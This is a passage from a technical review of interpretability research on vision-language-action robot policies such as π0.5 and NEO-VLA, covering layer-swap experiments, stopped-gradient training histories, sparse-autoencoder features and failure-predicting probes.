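Fan and colleagues point out a confound in the policies that use only the first layers, which also have shorter backbones because the researchers removed the layers that the expert didn't use. In the frozen runs, this should matter little for accuracy. A transformer's later layers can't affect the keys and values of its earlier ones, so the expert would have received the same input with the other layers in place. In the fine-tuned runs, the removed layers could matter if another loss, such as text prediction, trained the full backbone. The comparison between spread layers and late layers avoids the problem, since both kinds of policy keep all 40 layers.

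### Swapping cached keys and values

To find out which layers a trained policy uses, the researchers took versions with spread layers and, one expert layer at a time, replaced the keys and values with ones from a different observation and task. They then measured the error in the predicted gripper movement. Swaps at backbone layers 0–10 increased the error most. As a control, they added random noise to the expert's residual stream, matched in size to the change the swap had caused. The noise left the error within 0.004 cm of its normal value, so the increase came from the content of the swapped keys and values.

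In another test, only one kind of input was masked at a time. Masking the wrist camera's image changed the action most at layers 6–10. Masking the instruction had the largest effect at layer 0, with a smaller peak near layer 17.

The peak at layer 0 shows that the expert is using the words themselves, because the keys and values of that layer come straight from the word embeddings, before any attention has taken place. In the model as Fan and colleagues describe it, the images come before the instruction and the text is causal, so image tokens can't contain the goal as they do in π0.5. The NEO-VLA expert may therefore do some of the matching between words and objects that the backbone does in π0.5.

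### Gradients and the late layers

Fine-tuning the whole model helped most when the expert had only late layers. Success rose by 5.8 points with layers 12–39 and by 4.4 points with spread layers, but didn't rise with layers 0–27. Training the backbone on the action loss seems to make its late layers more useful for control. The gain was largest on the Spatial tasks, where the late-layer policy improved from 78.4% to 94.6%. The late layers of the original backbone may have lost precise positions that language tasks rarely require, and the gradient may have restored them.

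The comparison between spread and late layers avoids the depth confound but gives weaker support. The advantage of spread layers shrank from 4.2 points to 2.8, which could easily be chance. The advantage of layers 0–27 over late ones shrank from 8.2 points to 2.1, about five standard errors, but that comparison involves backbones of different depths. The researchers also didn't probe the fine-tuned layers. The gradient passes through the late layers to the early ones, so the late layers could have improved because they received better input from the early ones.

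In another experiment, the same kind of expert scored 79.5% with a frozen Qwen3-VL, a conventional backbone that has an image encoder, and 90.8% with full fine-tuning. Training only the expert and the image encoder gave 89.2%, so most of the benefit came from changing how the model processes images before the language layers. Giving the expert direct access to the encoder's intermediate features did not help, and with a frozen backbone it lowered the score to 64.9%.

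None of these runs combined a stopped gradient with action tokens. The frozen backbone is the extreme case of insulation, with no action training. In an insulated backbone, the token loss could still change the late layers, but it trains them to predict tokens, which may not require the same features as continuous control.

Training on actions can also make late layers worse at representing space. Hackett, Denis-Remillard and Cassou (2026), in *From Recovery to Drop-off*, compared MolmoAct2's backbone with the vision-language model it started from. At each of 36 layers, they trained a probe to estimate the distance to every point in the image and measured the share of pixels where the estimate was within 25% of a reference. In the original model, this share rose towards the last layer, where it was 0.75. In MolmoAct2, it fell steeply over the last eight layers, to 0.51. Removing the feed-forward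 outputs of the last three layers from the residual stream raised it to 0.58.

MolmoAct2 first learned action tokens, then gained an expert with the gradient stopped, and finally trained on LIBERO with the gradient flowing. Hackett and colleagues compared only the start and the end, so any of these stages could have caused the loss of depth information. Their result is compatible with NEO-VLA's. MolmoAct2's expert can read every backbone layer, including the middle ones, which lost the least depth information. When an expert can read only late layers, the gradient favors keeping spatial detail there.

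### Early layers in one model and late layers in another

The π0.5 expert can manage with layers 14–16 of 18, and a NEO-VLA expert with layers 0–13 of 40. One reason for the difference is that the layer numbers do not mark the same stage of processing. In π0.5, a separate encoder has already analysed the image before it reaches layer 0 of the backbone. In NEO-VLA, the first backbone layers have to do that work. (Numbering also varies between papers. *Decoupled Early Exits for Task-Dependent Compute Allocation in Flow-Matching VLAs* (2026) pairs each expert layer with the backbone layer numbered one lower, so a difference of one layer means little.)

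The encoder can't be the whole explanation, because NEO-VLA's early layers would then correspond to π0.5's encoder, which the π0.5 expert never attends to. The attention masks may matter more. In π0.5, goal information takes several layers to reach the image tokens, so an expert that relies on image patches marked by the goal has to use the later layers. NEO-VLA's image tokens never receive the goal, so its expert benefits less from using later layers.

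The two studies also measured different things. Fan and colleagues measured how much a swap increased the error, which any misleading input can increase. The π0.5 study tested whether patches moved the arm towards a particular other object. Early keys and values might supply detail that makes a movement accurate, while later ones determine the target. A disturbance in an early expert layer can also grow over more layers.

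Masking experiments inside the backbone give some further evidence that early layers matter for action. In *Look Before Acting* (2026), hiding the image tokens of task-relevant objects raised the action error most when done in early layers. But other tokens may already have copied information from the object tokens by the later layers, so the result doesn't show that the policy uses early features directly for its actions.

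### Changed instructions inside the expert

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the effect of language in the expert's own layers. They took 10,000 frames from recorded LIBERO-10 demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways: using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming absent objects, or removing the text. They then patched the output of the attention step in each expert layer, just before the feed-forward step.

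In π0.5, the changes had the most effect in the first few layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12. Reversed directions stood out at layer 1. In GR00T N1.7, the effects were concentrated in layers 0–10 of 32, and reversed directions stood out at layers 3, 5 and 7. The layer pattern for π0.5 is only a rough guide because it relies on gradient estimates that direct patching did not confirm.

Naming an absent object made surprisingly little difference to either model. The knockout results suggest that the policy can usually infer the task from a LIBERO-10 scene, so it can ignore a noun that matches nothing in view. Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge that they probably underestimate the influence of language by using such scenes. The Goal tasks would have been a harder test.

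The early effects in π0.5 are compatible with the success of the robot that had no access to the backbone before layer 14, because an ordinary expert can use early layers when they are available without needing them. The measures also differ, since Wulff and Cangelosi measured small changes in a predicted movement, while the robot trials counted completed tasks.

The pattern in GR00T N1.7 also shows a limit of the method, because a layer can respond to a changed instruction without reading from the backbone directly. The model's even-numbered layers use cross-attention and its odd-numbered layers use self-attention, so only the even-numbered layers read from the backbone. Layers 3, 5 and 7 still respond because earlier cross-attention layers have already brought in information about the instruction, and self-attention passes it on.

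In π0.5, action tokens attend to the backbone and to each other in the same layer. The attention output is the sum $P_{ab}V_b + P_{aa}V_a$ after a linear map, where the first term comes from the backbone and the second from the action tokens. Patching this output replaces both terms, so an effect at layer 6 could come from what the action tokens have just taken from the backbone or from what they have exchanged among themselves. The size of the output also isn't enough to determine its influence. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) describes how each π0.5 expert layer multiplies the output by a gate, which depends on the denoising step, before adding it to the residual stream.

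### Attention and the feed-forward layers

These experiments show that π0.5 depends on what its expert obtains through attention, and that the image tokens already contain the goal by the time the expert reads them. It remains unclear whether motor representations concentrate in the attention itself, because every intervention also changes the input to the feed-forward layers that follow.

Replacing or blocking the attention output does not show whether the backbone or the expert computes the elbow angle. In the two-link arm, the elbow has to bend by 90° when the cup is at (30, 30) and by 67° when it is at (40, 30). Suppose the backbone holds only the cup's position, attention copies it to an action token, and the expert's feed-forward layers compute the angle. Replacing the attention output with the one from the other scene then moves the elbow by 23°. If the backbone has already computed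 the angle and attention copies that instead, the same replacement also moves the elbow by 23°. Blocking the attention ruins the reach in both cases.

Attention is better suited to copying information than to calculating with it. For a given set of attention weights, its output is only a weighted average of the values, followed by a linear map. The weights can contribute to the calculation, for example by being larger for the patch that shows the cup, but a feed-forward layer can more easily compute a nonlinear relation like the one between position and elbow angle.

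The architecture described in *MolmoAct2* (2026) would make the distinction easier to test. Each block of its expert has a self-attention step, a cross-attention step and a feed-forward step, and each step adds to the residual stream separately. A researcher could train one probe on the cross-attention output and another on the feed-forward output. If the first recovered only the cup's position and the second also recovered the elbow angle, the calculation would probably be happening in the feed-forward step.

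The most direct evidence so far about the expert's feed-forward layers comes from Grant and colleagues, who removed the contribution of a single layer and found that SmolVLA's success dropped. This shows that the layers contribute to the movement, but not whether they compute the path or refine one the expert received from the backbone.

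## How much of the evidence comes from models with stopped gradients

Developers usually train a robot policy on a large mixture of data and then fine-tune it for one robot or benchmark. If they stop the expert's gradient only in the first stage, it can still change the backbone during fine-tuning. Most of the internal measurements described so far come from fine-tuned policies, so their relevance to insulation depends on whether the gradient was also stopped during fine-tuning.

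### The training history of π0.5

The name π0.5 covers more than one training recipe. In the original version, the expert's gradient reached the backbone in the final stage. Outside researchers can download different π0.5 weights from *openpi*, Physical Intelligence's public repository of models and training code, which lists them as trained with knowledge insulation.

The repository also contains two fine-tuned checkpoints that interpretability researchers use. It describes π0.5-DROID as fine-tuned with insulation, but its entry for π0.5-LIBERO mentions only the benchmark. Swann and colleagues, who studied both checkpoints, write that both were fine-tuned with insulation.

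The public openpi code suggests that they are wrong about LIBERO. For π0.5 it supports only the flow-matching head, so it has no loss on action tokens. If it also stopped the gradient, fine-tuning would train only the action expert and leave the backbone unchanged. The developers of VLABench, another manipulation benchmark, fine-tuned π0.5 with the stop-gradient enabled in a modified copy of openpi, which they would hardly have needed if the standard code already stopped the gradient. The LIBERO checkpoint was therefore probably pretrained with the stop-gradient and fine-tuned without it. This is an inference from documentation, and Physical Intelligence could have produced the released checkpoint with internal code.

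Researchers who fine-tune π0.5 often use LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library. LeRobot's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)* also supports only the flow-matching head, because Physical Intelligence did not release the action-token part of the model. Choghari and colleagues had to add insulation to LeRobot's version before testing it.

| Policy | Expert's gradient before fine-tuning | Expert's gradient in fine-tuning |
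|---|---|---|
| π0.5-DROID | stopped | stopped |
| π0.5-LIBERO | stopped | probably not stopped (sources disagree) |
| π0.5 for VLABench | stopped | stopped |
| FineART-VLA | stopped | stopped in two versions, not in two others |
| LabVLA | no expert at first, then stopped | unclear |
| MolmoAct2 on LIBERO | stopped | not stopped |

A policy's published description can mislead readers about which results come from insulated models. Choghari and colleagues present FineART-VLA as an insulated policy, but two of their most striking results compare versions without insulation. In these comparisons, training the backbone to name subtasks raised success at putting a donut in the correct bin from 32% to 100%, and success at preparing breakfast under step-by-step human guidance from 16% to 76%.

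LabVLA's training history is uncertain for a different reason. Ren and colleagues stopped the gradient when they attached the expert, then fine-tuned the policy on laboratory tasks. They say they used the same objective for fine-tuning, which could mean the flow loss alone or the whole insulated loss. They also raised the backbone's learning rate fivefold for this stage, so the backbone could have changed considerably under either loss.

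### What this means for the evidence from π0.5

The best causal evidence for motor information in the backbone comes from the LIBERO checkpoint. When Swann and colleagues steered two of its features, the arm hovered over an object or skipped the grasp. If fine-tuning let the expert's gradient through, that gradient may have helped form those features. The attention-knockout experiments also used a LIBERO version of π0.5, so the same doubt applies to the finding that image tokens carry the goal.

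The DROID checkpoint is safer evidence because Physical Intelligence and Swann's team agree that its fine-tuning was insulated. Feature F399 in its backbone activates when the gripper closes on an object and again when the robot puts it down. Swann and colleagues regard it as the counterpart of the grasp-and-release feature in the LIBERO version, though its timing is less precise. Another feature, F158, activates at transitions between stages of a task. In a recording of a robot moving eight bottles, it activated 16 times, each time when a bottle came into the wrist camera's view or the destination plate became visible during a grasp.

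An insulated backbone can therefore contain features that follow the phases of a movement. It is less certain that these features control the movement, because the team steered its named features only in LIBERO simulation. Grant and colleagues cite a hardware test by Swann's team in which features of π0.5 changed which object a DROID robot chose without an instruction. That would be causal evidence about the choice of goal, but not about the arm's path.

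The disputed training history also makes the two checkpoints harder to compare. Swann and colleagues attribute the DROID version's larger share of general features to its more varied data, with 1,545 distinct tasks in their sample against 40 in LIBERO. But if only the DROID version was fine-tuned with insulation, insulation could account for some of the difference. Testing ordinary and insulated fine-tuning on the same dataset would help separate the two explanations.

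### Frozen backbones as a limiting case

Stopping the expert's gradient without giving the backbone another loss effectively freezes the backbone. Its weights then change only through *weight decay*, a small shrinkage that some optimisers apply regardless of the gradient. If the VLABench code trains only with the flow loss, as openpi does, the model's backbone stayed essentially fixed during fine-tuning.

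But that backbone had learned action tokens in pretraining. A backbone taken straight from a vision-language model and then frozen has never been trained on the robot's actions, so anything the policy has learned about moving the robot must be in the expert or in a trained projection between the two networks, though the backbone can still represent where the cup is.

The frozen case is the clearest example of motor learning outside the backbone. But insulation adds a loss that trains the backbone to predict movements, so NEO-VLA's results with frozen backbones may not hold for insulated ones.

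SmolVLA and the GR00T models need the same caution. Cross-attention works with either a frozen or a trainable backbone, so we can't tell from their architecture how they were trained. In SmolVLA, injection into the expert redirects the arm more often than injection into the backbone. That result describes a backbone that never learned from actions if the backbone stayed frozen, or a policy without insulation if the expert's gradient reached it. An insulated backbone might respond differently from both, since it has learned to predict action tokens. The same reasoning applies to the experiments on GR00T N1.5 and N1.7.

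### Features with and without insulation on DROID

Swann and colleagues directly compared the features of insulated and ordinary policies only once, using a single insulated checkpoint and four checkpoints of π0.5 from ordinary fine-tuning on DROID, taken after 10,000, 30,000, 60,000 and 90,000 steps. The scores below are for features from layer 5 of the backbone.

Swann and colleagues plotted two of the measures in their generality classifier. *Episode coverage* is the share of recordings in which a feature appears, and *relative run length* is the average length of its active periods as a share of the recording. A feature that switches on for three separate 10-timestep grasps in a 300-timestep recording has a relative run length of 10/300, or about 0.03. One that stays on throughout because it responds to a particular kitchen has a relative run length of 1. They treat high coverage and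 short runs as signs of a general feature.

During ordinary fine-tuning, coverage fell and run length rose, so the features became less general by both measures. The insulated checkpoint showed the opposite pattern on both.

The team also calculated each feature's generality score. The formula for DROID has the same form as the one for LIBERO, with different weights:

$$P = \sigma\big(-1.78 + 0.74\,\bar{o} + 2.36\,c + 0.35\,\bar{a} - 1.04\,\bar{\ell}\big)$$

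where $c$ is coverage, $\bar{\ell}$ run length, $\bar{o}$ the number of activations per recording and $\bar{a}$ peak strength.

| Fine-tuning on DROID | Median generality score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, 10,000 steps | 0.190 |
| Ordinary, 30,000 steps | 0.181 |
| Ordinary, 60,000 steps | 0.179 |
| Ordinary, 90,000 steps | 0.181 |
| Insulated | 0.206 |

The insulated checkpoint has the highest median, 0.206, but the difference is small. If only coverage changed, the typical feature in an ordinary checkpoint would have to appear in only about 4 to 7 more recordings out of every 100 to match it. All five medians are far below 0.5, so the classifier would label the typical feature memorized with or without insulation.

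As in LIBERO, though, the classifier scores some general features too low. Feature F1381 is active when the robot grasps metal, glass, paper or plastic lids in many different scenes, and Swann and colleagues consider it general. But lids are rare in DROID, and the feature stays on for nearly the whole recording, so the formula gives it a score of only 0.18. A 0.02 increase in the median score could therefore mean that features respond to more situations, or just that they switch off sooner.

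With only one insulated checkpoint, it is also hard to tell how much of the difference is due to chance. The four ordinary medians span a range of 0.011, and the insulated one is 0.016 above the highest of them. Repeating the fine-tuning, or training another autoencoder on the same checkpoint, could shift the medians by a similar amount. The strongest features in the LIBERO version reappeared when the team retrained its autoencoder, but that does not show how much the median score varies.

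A single insulated checkpoint also doesn't show how generality changes during insulated training. Swann and colleagues write that insulation "appears to reverse this decline", but the reported medians do not include the model before fine-tuning. So insulation may have preserved existing general features, or the backbone may have gained new ones from the action tokens. Even in ordinary fine-tuning, the median fell only between 10,000 and 30,000 steps and then stayed almost level.

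The comparison probably also changed more than the stop-gradient. The insulated checkpoint appears to be the one Physical Intelligence released. If Swann's team trained the ordinary checkpoints with the public code, those backbones learned only from the flow loss, whereas the insulated backbone would have learned from action tokens instead. The tokens could have produced the more general features. The public code also differs slightly from the company's own pipeline in how it loads data and represents actions, according to *Training on DROID*, Physical Intelligence's guide to fine-tuning with that code.

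In the body of their paper, Swann and colleagues call the shifts subtle, say that their results "weakly suggest" that such measures can track generality during training, and ask for a more rigorous evaluation. They are less careful in the abstract, where they state that insulation "promotes more general features".

Finding more general features in the backbone would not show where the policy computes its movements, either. A general feature might recognise lids, mark the end of a grasp or encode the direction of a reach, and only some of these are motor information. The comparison of medians also leaves out the expert. If insulation shifts motor computation into the expert, the expert's features should differ between the two kinds of fine-tuning. The team had already trained autoencoders on expert layers of the released models, so it could use the same method to test this.

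### Why different model families cannot isolate the gradient

Comparing an insulated policy with a different policy doesn't make up for the shortage of matched checkpoints, because the two differ in more than whether gradients are stopped. OpenVLA, for instance, has no separate expert, and its action loss trains the whole network. Swann and colleagues classified only 42 of its 9,389 features as general, a much smaller share than in either version of π0.5. But OpenVLA has a 7-billion-parameter language model, and they analysed it on 428 recordings of 10 tasks, compared with 1,693 recordings of 40 tasks for π0.5-LIBERO. They also sorted its features with a classifier fitted to π0.5. Any of these differences could have lowered the share.

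The policies that Grant and colleagues compared differ just as much. They range from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, generate actions by several methods, and connect vision, language and action in different ways. A contrast between π0.5 and SmolVLA reflects all of these differences as well as any effect of stopping the gradient.

Success rates on simulated laboratory tasks show how easily such comparisons can mislead. In tests by Ren and colleagues under familiar conditions, LabVLA averaged 71.1%, π0 63.3% and π0.5 52.4%. Insulation would appear to raise success by about 8 percentage points if LabVLA is compared with π0, but to lower it by about 11 if the comparison uses π0.5, whose released weights come from insulated pretraining. The three policies differ in their training data, and LabVLA also has a different backbone, so neither difference is a reliable estimate of insulation's effect.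 Comparisons of internal features have the same problem, and the features may not correspond between models.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) addresses this lack of correspondence in comparing vision-language-action models with world-action models, which also predict future images. It groups internal states by role, such as representing the current image or the coming action, and applies Swann and colleagues' four measures within each group. Matching roles makes the comparison more meaningful but doesn't remove differences in size, data or training.

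### Matched training runs

To isolate the effect of stopping gradients, researchers need to compare policies that share their starting weights, data and losses. The four versions of FineART-VLA come close. Choghari and colleagues trained each for 300,000 steps from the same weights, with the same optimiser settings and batch size, and all four backbones learned from action tokens.

The team tested these versions and recorded both full successes and the average share of each task that the robot completed. Stopping the gradient raised this share from 67.6% to 72.6% with subtask training, and from 59.1% to 67.1% without it. The effect varied between tasks. With subtask training, the insulated policy folded a towel in 32% of attempts, compared with 44% for the policy without insulation. Like other behavioural results, these scores do not show which network was responsible.

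Ren and colleagues write in LabVLA that training the backbone directly with the flow loss made its representations "less reliable for downstream attention". They give no measurement and report no matched runs with and without insulation, so the claim is best read as an observation made during development.

X Square Robot measured backbone updates and expert error during matched training runs, but these measurements do not show what the backbone or the expert represents.

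Researchers could get closer to an answer by training the same probes and autoencoders on both networks in matched versions of FineART-VLA. If stopping the gradient shifts motor computation, a probe for the elbow's path might do worse on the insulated backbone's keys and values but equally well on the expert's later layers. Every version started from π0.5's insulated weights, so this would test the effect of letting the expert's gradient reach a backbone that already predicts actions. The runs by X Square Robot and by Hancock and colleagues would be better suited to testing where motor representations first form, because they attached new experts to backbones that had not yet learned the action tokens.

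## Whether a smaller module is easier to interpret

The *interpretability burden* of a robot policy is the part of its control behaviour that its developers cannot yet explain or predict from its internal states. Suppose an arm passes to the left of a bottle on its way to a cup. The whole movement is part of the burden if the developers can only watch the arm, but not if they could have predicted the left turn from the network's states and know which states caused it. To the extent that stopping the gradient moves motor computation into the action expert, the burden could shrink because the expert is small, or grow because researchers have fewer methods for interpreting it.

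Researchers have no agreed measure of how hard a module is to interpret. Counting parameters or internal states measures how much there is to inspect. A more demanding test is to label an internal state, predict what the robot will do when someone changes it, and count how often the prediction is right. A small network can still do badly on this test.

### Why the burden might be lighter

The π0.5 expert has about a tenth of the backbone's parameters and receives all its information about the scene through the key-value cache. A researcher can save that cache and rerun the expert on it with different noise, so any difference between the resulting movements must come from the noise.

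The expert's output is also easy to measure because an action chunk in LIBERO is 350 numbers with a physical meaning. Judging a language model's answer, by contrast, may require a human reader.

The half-finished chunk that passes between denoising steps is readable too. Because training uses straight lines from noise to movement, a researcher can extend the line from any step to its end:

$$\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

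If the chunk's sideways entry is 2 cm at $t = 0.3$ and its predicted direction is 10 cm, the expert's projected final value for that entry is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 cm. Repeating this calculation at all ten steps would show when the path settles on the left or right of the bottle, but it wouldn't explain why the path settles there.

The backbone might also become easier to interpret. If the expert's gradients do not alter it, tools made for language models may keep working on it. For example, the *logit lens* applies a language model's output matrix to the vector at a middle layer and lists the words that score highest. But an insulated backbone still changes, because it learns action tokens. Even in joint training, X Square Robot traced only about 5% of the backbone's later updates to the flow loss, so stopping that gradient may preserve less of the original backbone than it seems to.

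Finding words in a backbone also doesn't guarantee that they can be used to control the arm. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 to move a real arm towards red or yellow chips. Using Häon and colleagues' method, they searched the backbone's feed-forward layers for directions associated with colour words. They then strengthened six directions for one colour while the instruction was only "Approach the chips." Over ten runs per condition, the arm did not consistently approach the matching colour, and the results overlapped with those for random directions. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better. It is unclear whether the expert's gradient reached this backbone during fine-tuning, so a backbone insulated from that gradient might respond differently.

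### Counting the work in one action chunk

The parameter count doesn't include how often each network runs. With three cameras, the π0.5 backbone processes about 800 tokens, 768 of them from images. It runs once per chunk, while the expert runs ten times.

| For one action chunk | Backbone | Action expert |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 3 billion | about 0.3 billion |
| Tokens in each pass | about 800 | 50 |
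| Passes | 1 | 10 |
| Token-passes | about 800 | 500 |
| Transformer layers in sequence | 18, after the image encoder | 180 |
| Numbers in the residual stream, over all layers | about 29 million | about 9 million |
| Parameters × token-passes | about 2.4 trillion | 0.15 trillion |

The expert has a tenth of the backbone's parameters but more than 60% as many token-passes, and it produces about a third as many internal numbers to inspect. Even with its repeated denoising steps, it does roughly a sixteenth of the backbone's arithmetic, estimated by multiplying parameters by token-passes. The repetition does make the chain of causes longer, because a small change in the first denoising step can alter the input to the nine steps that follow.

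These figures depend on the design. GR00T N1.5 predicts 16 actions in four steps, which makes 64 token-passes for the actions.

The amount of data affects what researchers save. Swann and colleagues estimated that saving every token at one backbone layer would take about 3.5 terabytes for their 2,000 DROID recordings. By the same arithmetic, saving all ten denoising steps at one expert layer would take about 1.2 terabytes. They averaged over tokens instead, and in the expert they saved only the last step. By then the planned movement is nearly final, so the saved data leave out most of the denoising that produced it.

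Testing an explanation also takes more resources than collecting the states, because the robot or simulator has to run the whole task. Grant and colleagues' study of six policies took about 10,000 GPU-hours, including the training of more than 520 sparse autoencoders.

### States without a vocabulary

The logit lens has no direct equivalent in the expert, because the expert outputs movements instead of words. Jeong and colleagues show mathematically that a language model's output matrix supplies a direction for each word, while a robot policy has no ready-made direction for a quantity such as the height of the cup after a given movement. Researchers therefore have to train a probe for each quantity they think of. In tests on OpenVLA-OFT, linear probes and linear steering were competitive with more flexible methods, but that policy has no separate expert. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues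 caution in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* that findings about language models do not carry over easily to policies that combine a transformer with a diffusion head.

As a partial substitute, a researcher could apply the expert's final projection, which outputs a direction of movement, to earlier layers. The result might be "3 cm to the left", which describes the movement but not the reason for it, such as a bottle in the way.

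Continuous outputs have an advantage, however, when researchers replace a network's states with a simpler description. Jin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on individual tokens, then ran each policy with the states at one layer replaced by the autoencoder's reconstruction. In the π0.5 expert, success stayed between 95.8% and 97.2% at all four layers tested, compared with 96.4% without the replacement. Success was equally high when the replacement was in the backbone. Success for OpenVLA, which outputs discrete action tokens, fell from 68% to 34.8% at the last layer and almost to zero at three earlier ones.

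OpenVLA chooses one of 256 bins for each of the seven numbers in an action, so a small reconstruction error can change one choice and then affect the later ones that depend on it. π0.5's action expert outputs continuous values, so the same kind of error shifts the movement only slightly. This makes the expert's states easier to approximate, although they are harder to name without a vocabulary of actions.

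### Averaging over action tokens

How well the reconstructions work depends on keeping the action tokens separate. Grant and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on individual tokens with ones trained on the average over all action tokens, and wrote the reconstructions from both back into the policy.

| Success rate with reconstructed states, % | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|
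| π0.5 | 81 | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 80 | 7 |
| SmolVLA | 67 | 66 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 80 | 83 |
| X-VLA (about 1 billion parameters) | 51 | 80 |

The averaged autoencoder for π0.5 explained more than 95% of the variation in its input, yet the policy almost always failed. Averaging can cause this. For example, if the gripper should stay open for the first 25 actions of a chunk and closed for the last 25, and the tokens represent these states as −1 and +1, the average is 0. An autoencoder can reproduce that 0 perfectly, but writing it back to all 50 tokens leaves the gripper half open throughout. A high reconstruction score therefore doesn't show that a description of the expert preserves the movement.

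The results for SmolVLA and GR00T show that not all experts fail this way. The failure also depends on how researchers write the states back. A second method adds only a correction and keeps whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. With this method, the collapse disappeared in OpenVLA-OFT, and averaging caused no collapse in GR00T or X-VLA either.

Swann and colleagues also averaged over action tokens when training autoencoders on expert layers 0, 5, 11 and 17. The expert's features switch on and off around grasps, and the team interprets them as motion primitives that encode characteristic directions of movement. The pattern appeared in both the LIBERO and DROID versions of π0.5, although one outputs gripper movements and the other joint positions.

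This is encouraging, but the researchers did not measure how many of the expert's features a person can interpret. They judged most backbone features interpretable from a sample of 120 features that included none from the expert. Averaged features might also identify the phase of a task without distinguishing the actions within a chunk. The researchers learned the expert's features from the last denoising step but steered with them at all ten, and the same direction may have a different effect at earlier steps.

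### Removing one feature

Jin and colleagues looked for a more systematic way to find features that matter. They first selected the few points needed to approximate the gripper's path with straight lines. Most runs had four to seven such points, often at moments such as a grasp or a release. They grouped similar moments within each task by camera image, robot state and time, then ranked features by how sharply their activity changed at those moments. For comparison, they ranked features by average activity over the whole task and picked some at random.

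To test a feature, they multiplied its activity $z_i$ by a factor $\alpha$ and changed the internal state $h$ accordingly:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction in the residual stream. Setting $\alpha = 0$ removes the feature and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

| Success after removing one feature, % | Sharpest change at events | Highest average activity | Random |
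|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 backbone, layer 5 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 expert, layer 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.7 |
| π0.5 expert, layer 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 73.0 |
| π0.5 expert, layer 11 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |
| π0.5 expert, layer 17 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |

Without any intervention, π0.5 succeeded about 96–97% of the time and OpenVLA 68%. In OpenVLA, the features ranked highest by events matter more than those ranked highest by activity. In the π0.5 expert, removing features chosen by either ranking stops the robot from succeeding, so we can infer little from the failures about what any one feature means.

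The features also don't seem to be task-specific. The researchers chose 30 expert features from events in specific LIBERO-10 tasks and weakened each by 30%. The success rate fell by 24.0 percentage points on the task the event came from and by 26.9 points on a different task.

Some of the damage may come from the size of the edit alone. Jin and colleagues compared edits of equal size at the expert's last layer. Weakening a selected autoencoder feature lowered success from 99% to 77%. Moving the state along a principal component direction lowered it almost as much, to 79.5%, and a random direction lowered it to 89%. When the team retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points, at most two of the five highest-ranked features matched between any two versions, so an explanation that relies on one named feature might not hold after retraining.

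The backbone's apparent robustness is similarly ambiguous. Removing 16 random features at once after its first layer cut success on the Goal tasks from 97.8% to 8.0%, while the same removal after layer 16 made almost no difference. An edit after layer 16 can reach the expert only through the last layer's keys and values, which may be why the late backbone looks unimportant.

Grant and colleagues found the same fragility in the π0.5 expert and GR00T N1.5's action module. In most layers of each, at least 40% of their tests of one feature on one task lowered success by 50 points or more. In SmolVLA's expert, the share was below 10% at nearly every layer. But, as in the injection experiments, they could edit only the feed-forward outputs in SmolVLA, so its lower share may be partly due to the gentler intervention.

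Gentler edits in π0.5 are more informative. Jin and colleagues found two features in expert layer 5 that, when amplified by half, made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 and 7.2 cm higher, and the robot completed all 50 of those trials. One of the two features came from the random group. In a follow-up, amplifying another feature linked to lifting did not make the robot lift the bowl higher when it had an unrelated instruction. Such features can adjust a movement already under way, but they don't appear to produce it.

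The researchers kept their edits small on the physical arm because stronger ones can cause large, sudden motions. The expert's sensitivity to edits therefore makes it riskier to test explanations on hardware.

### When a cheap estimate fails

An exhaustive search by activation patching would require 900 runs per observation for the π0.5 expert at a single denoising step, one for each of 18 layers and 50 tokens. Attribution patching, the cheaper estimate, multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted states at a layer by the gradient of the score $M$:

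$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupt}})^{\top}\,\nabla M(a_{\text{corrupt}})$$

The estimate assumes that the score changes at a constant rate from the corrupted state to the clean one. Suppose the score is a squared error, $M(a) = (a - 0.5)^2$, with a corrupted state of 0 and a clean state of 2. The gradient at 0 is −1, so the estimated effect is −2. The true effect is 2.25 − 0.25 = +2, so the estimate has the wrong sign.

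Wulff and Cangelosi compared the estimates with direct activation patching at a subset of layers. On GR00T N1.7 the two agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.946. On π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the worst errors, the estimates had the opposite sign from the measured effects. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35.

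Leaving out reversed directions raised the correlation only slightly, to 0.097. Agreement between the two methods' rankings of the effects rose more, from 0.097 to 0.251, but that increase could still be due to chance.

The number of layers can't explain the difference between the models by itself. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that errors build up as a change passes through more layers, but GR00T's action module has 32 layers and π0.5's expert has only 18. Researchers can still analyse the π0.5 expert by patching it directly, but they can't rely on the method that takes less compute to choose which parts to patch.

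Comparing internal states can mislead in a different way. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how much changing the instruction rearranged the states for different observations relative to each other. In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction in the instruction hardly changed this arrangement, yet it had some of the largest estimated effects on the movement. A monitor that checks only for large shifts in the action module's states could miss a change from "left" to "right".

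### Predicting failure from internal states

A monitor can be useful without a complete explanation of the policy, and reading one quantity that predicts failure may be enough. Yang and Mokalla did this with the π0.5 expert in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They saved its internal states and attention weights during LIBERO runs and trained probes to read the direction of the next action and the state of the gripper.

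The confidence of the direction probe was the strongest predictor of failure. Attention to the image tokens also helped predict it, while the gripper probe was weaker. The researchers compared the direction probe with probes trained on random labels to check that it needed meaningful ones. The expert's states can therefore support a useful and partly understandable warning even without a vocabulary. But the signals summarise whole episodes, so the result doesn't establish how early a warning would come.

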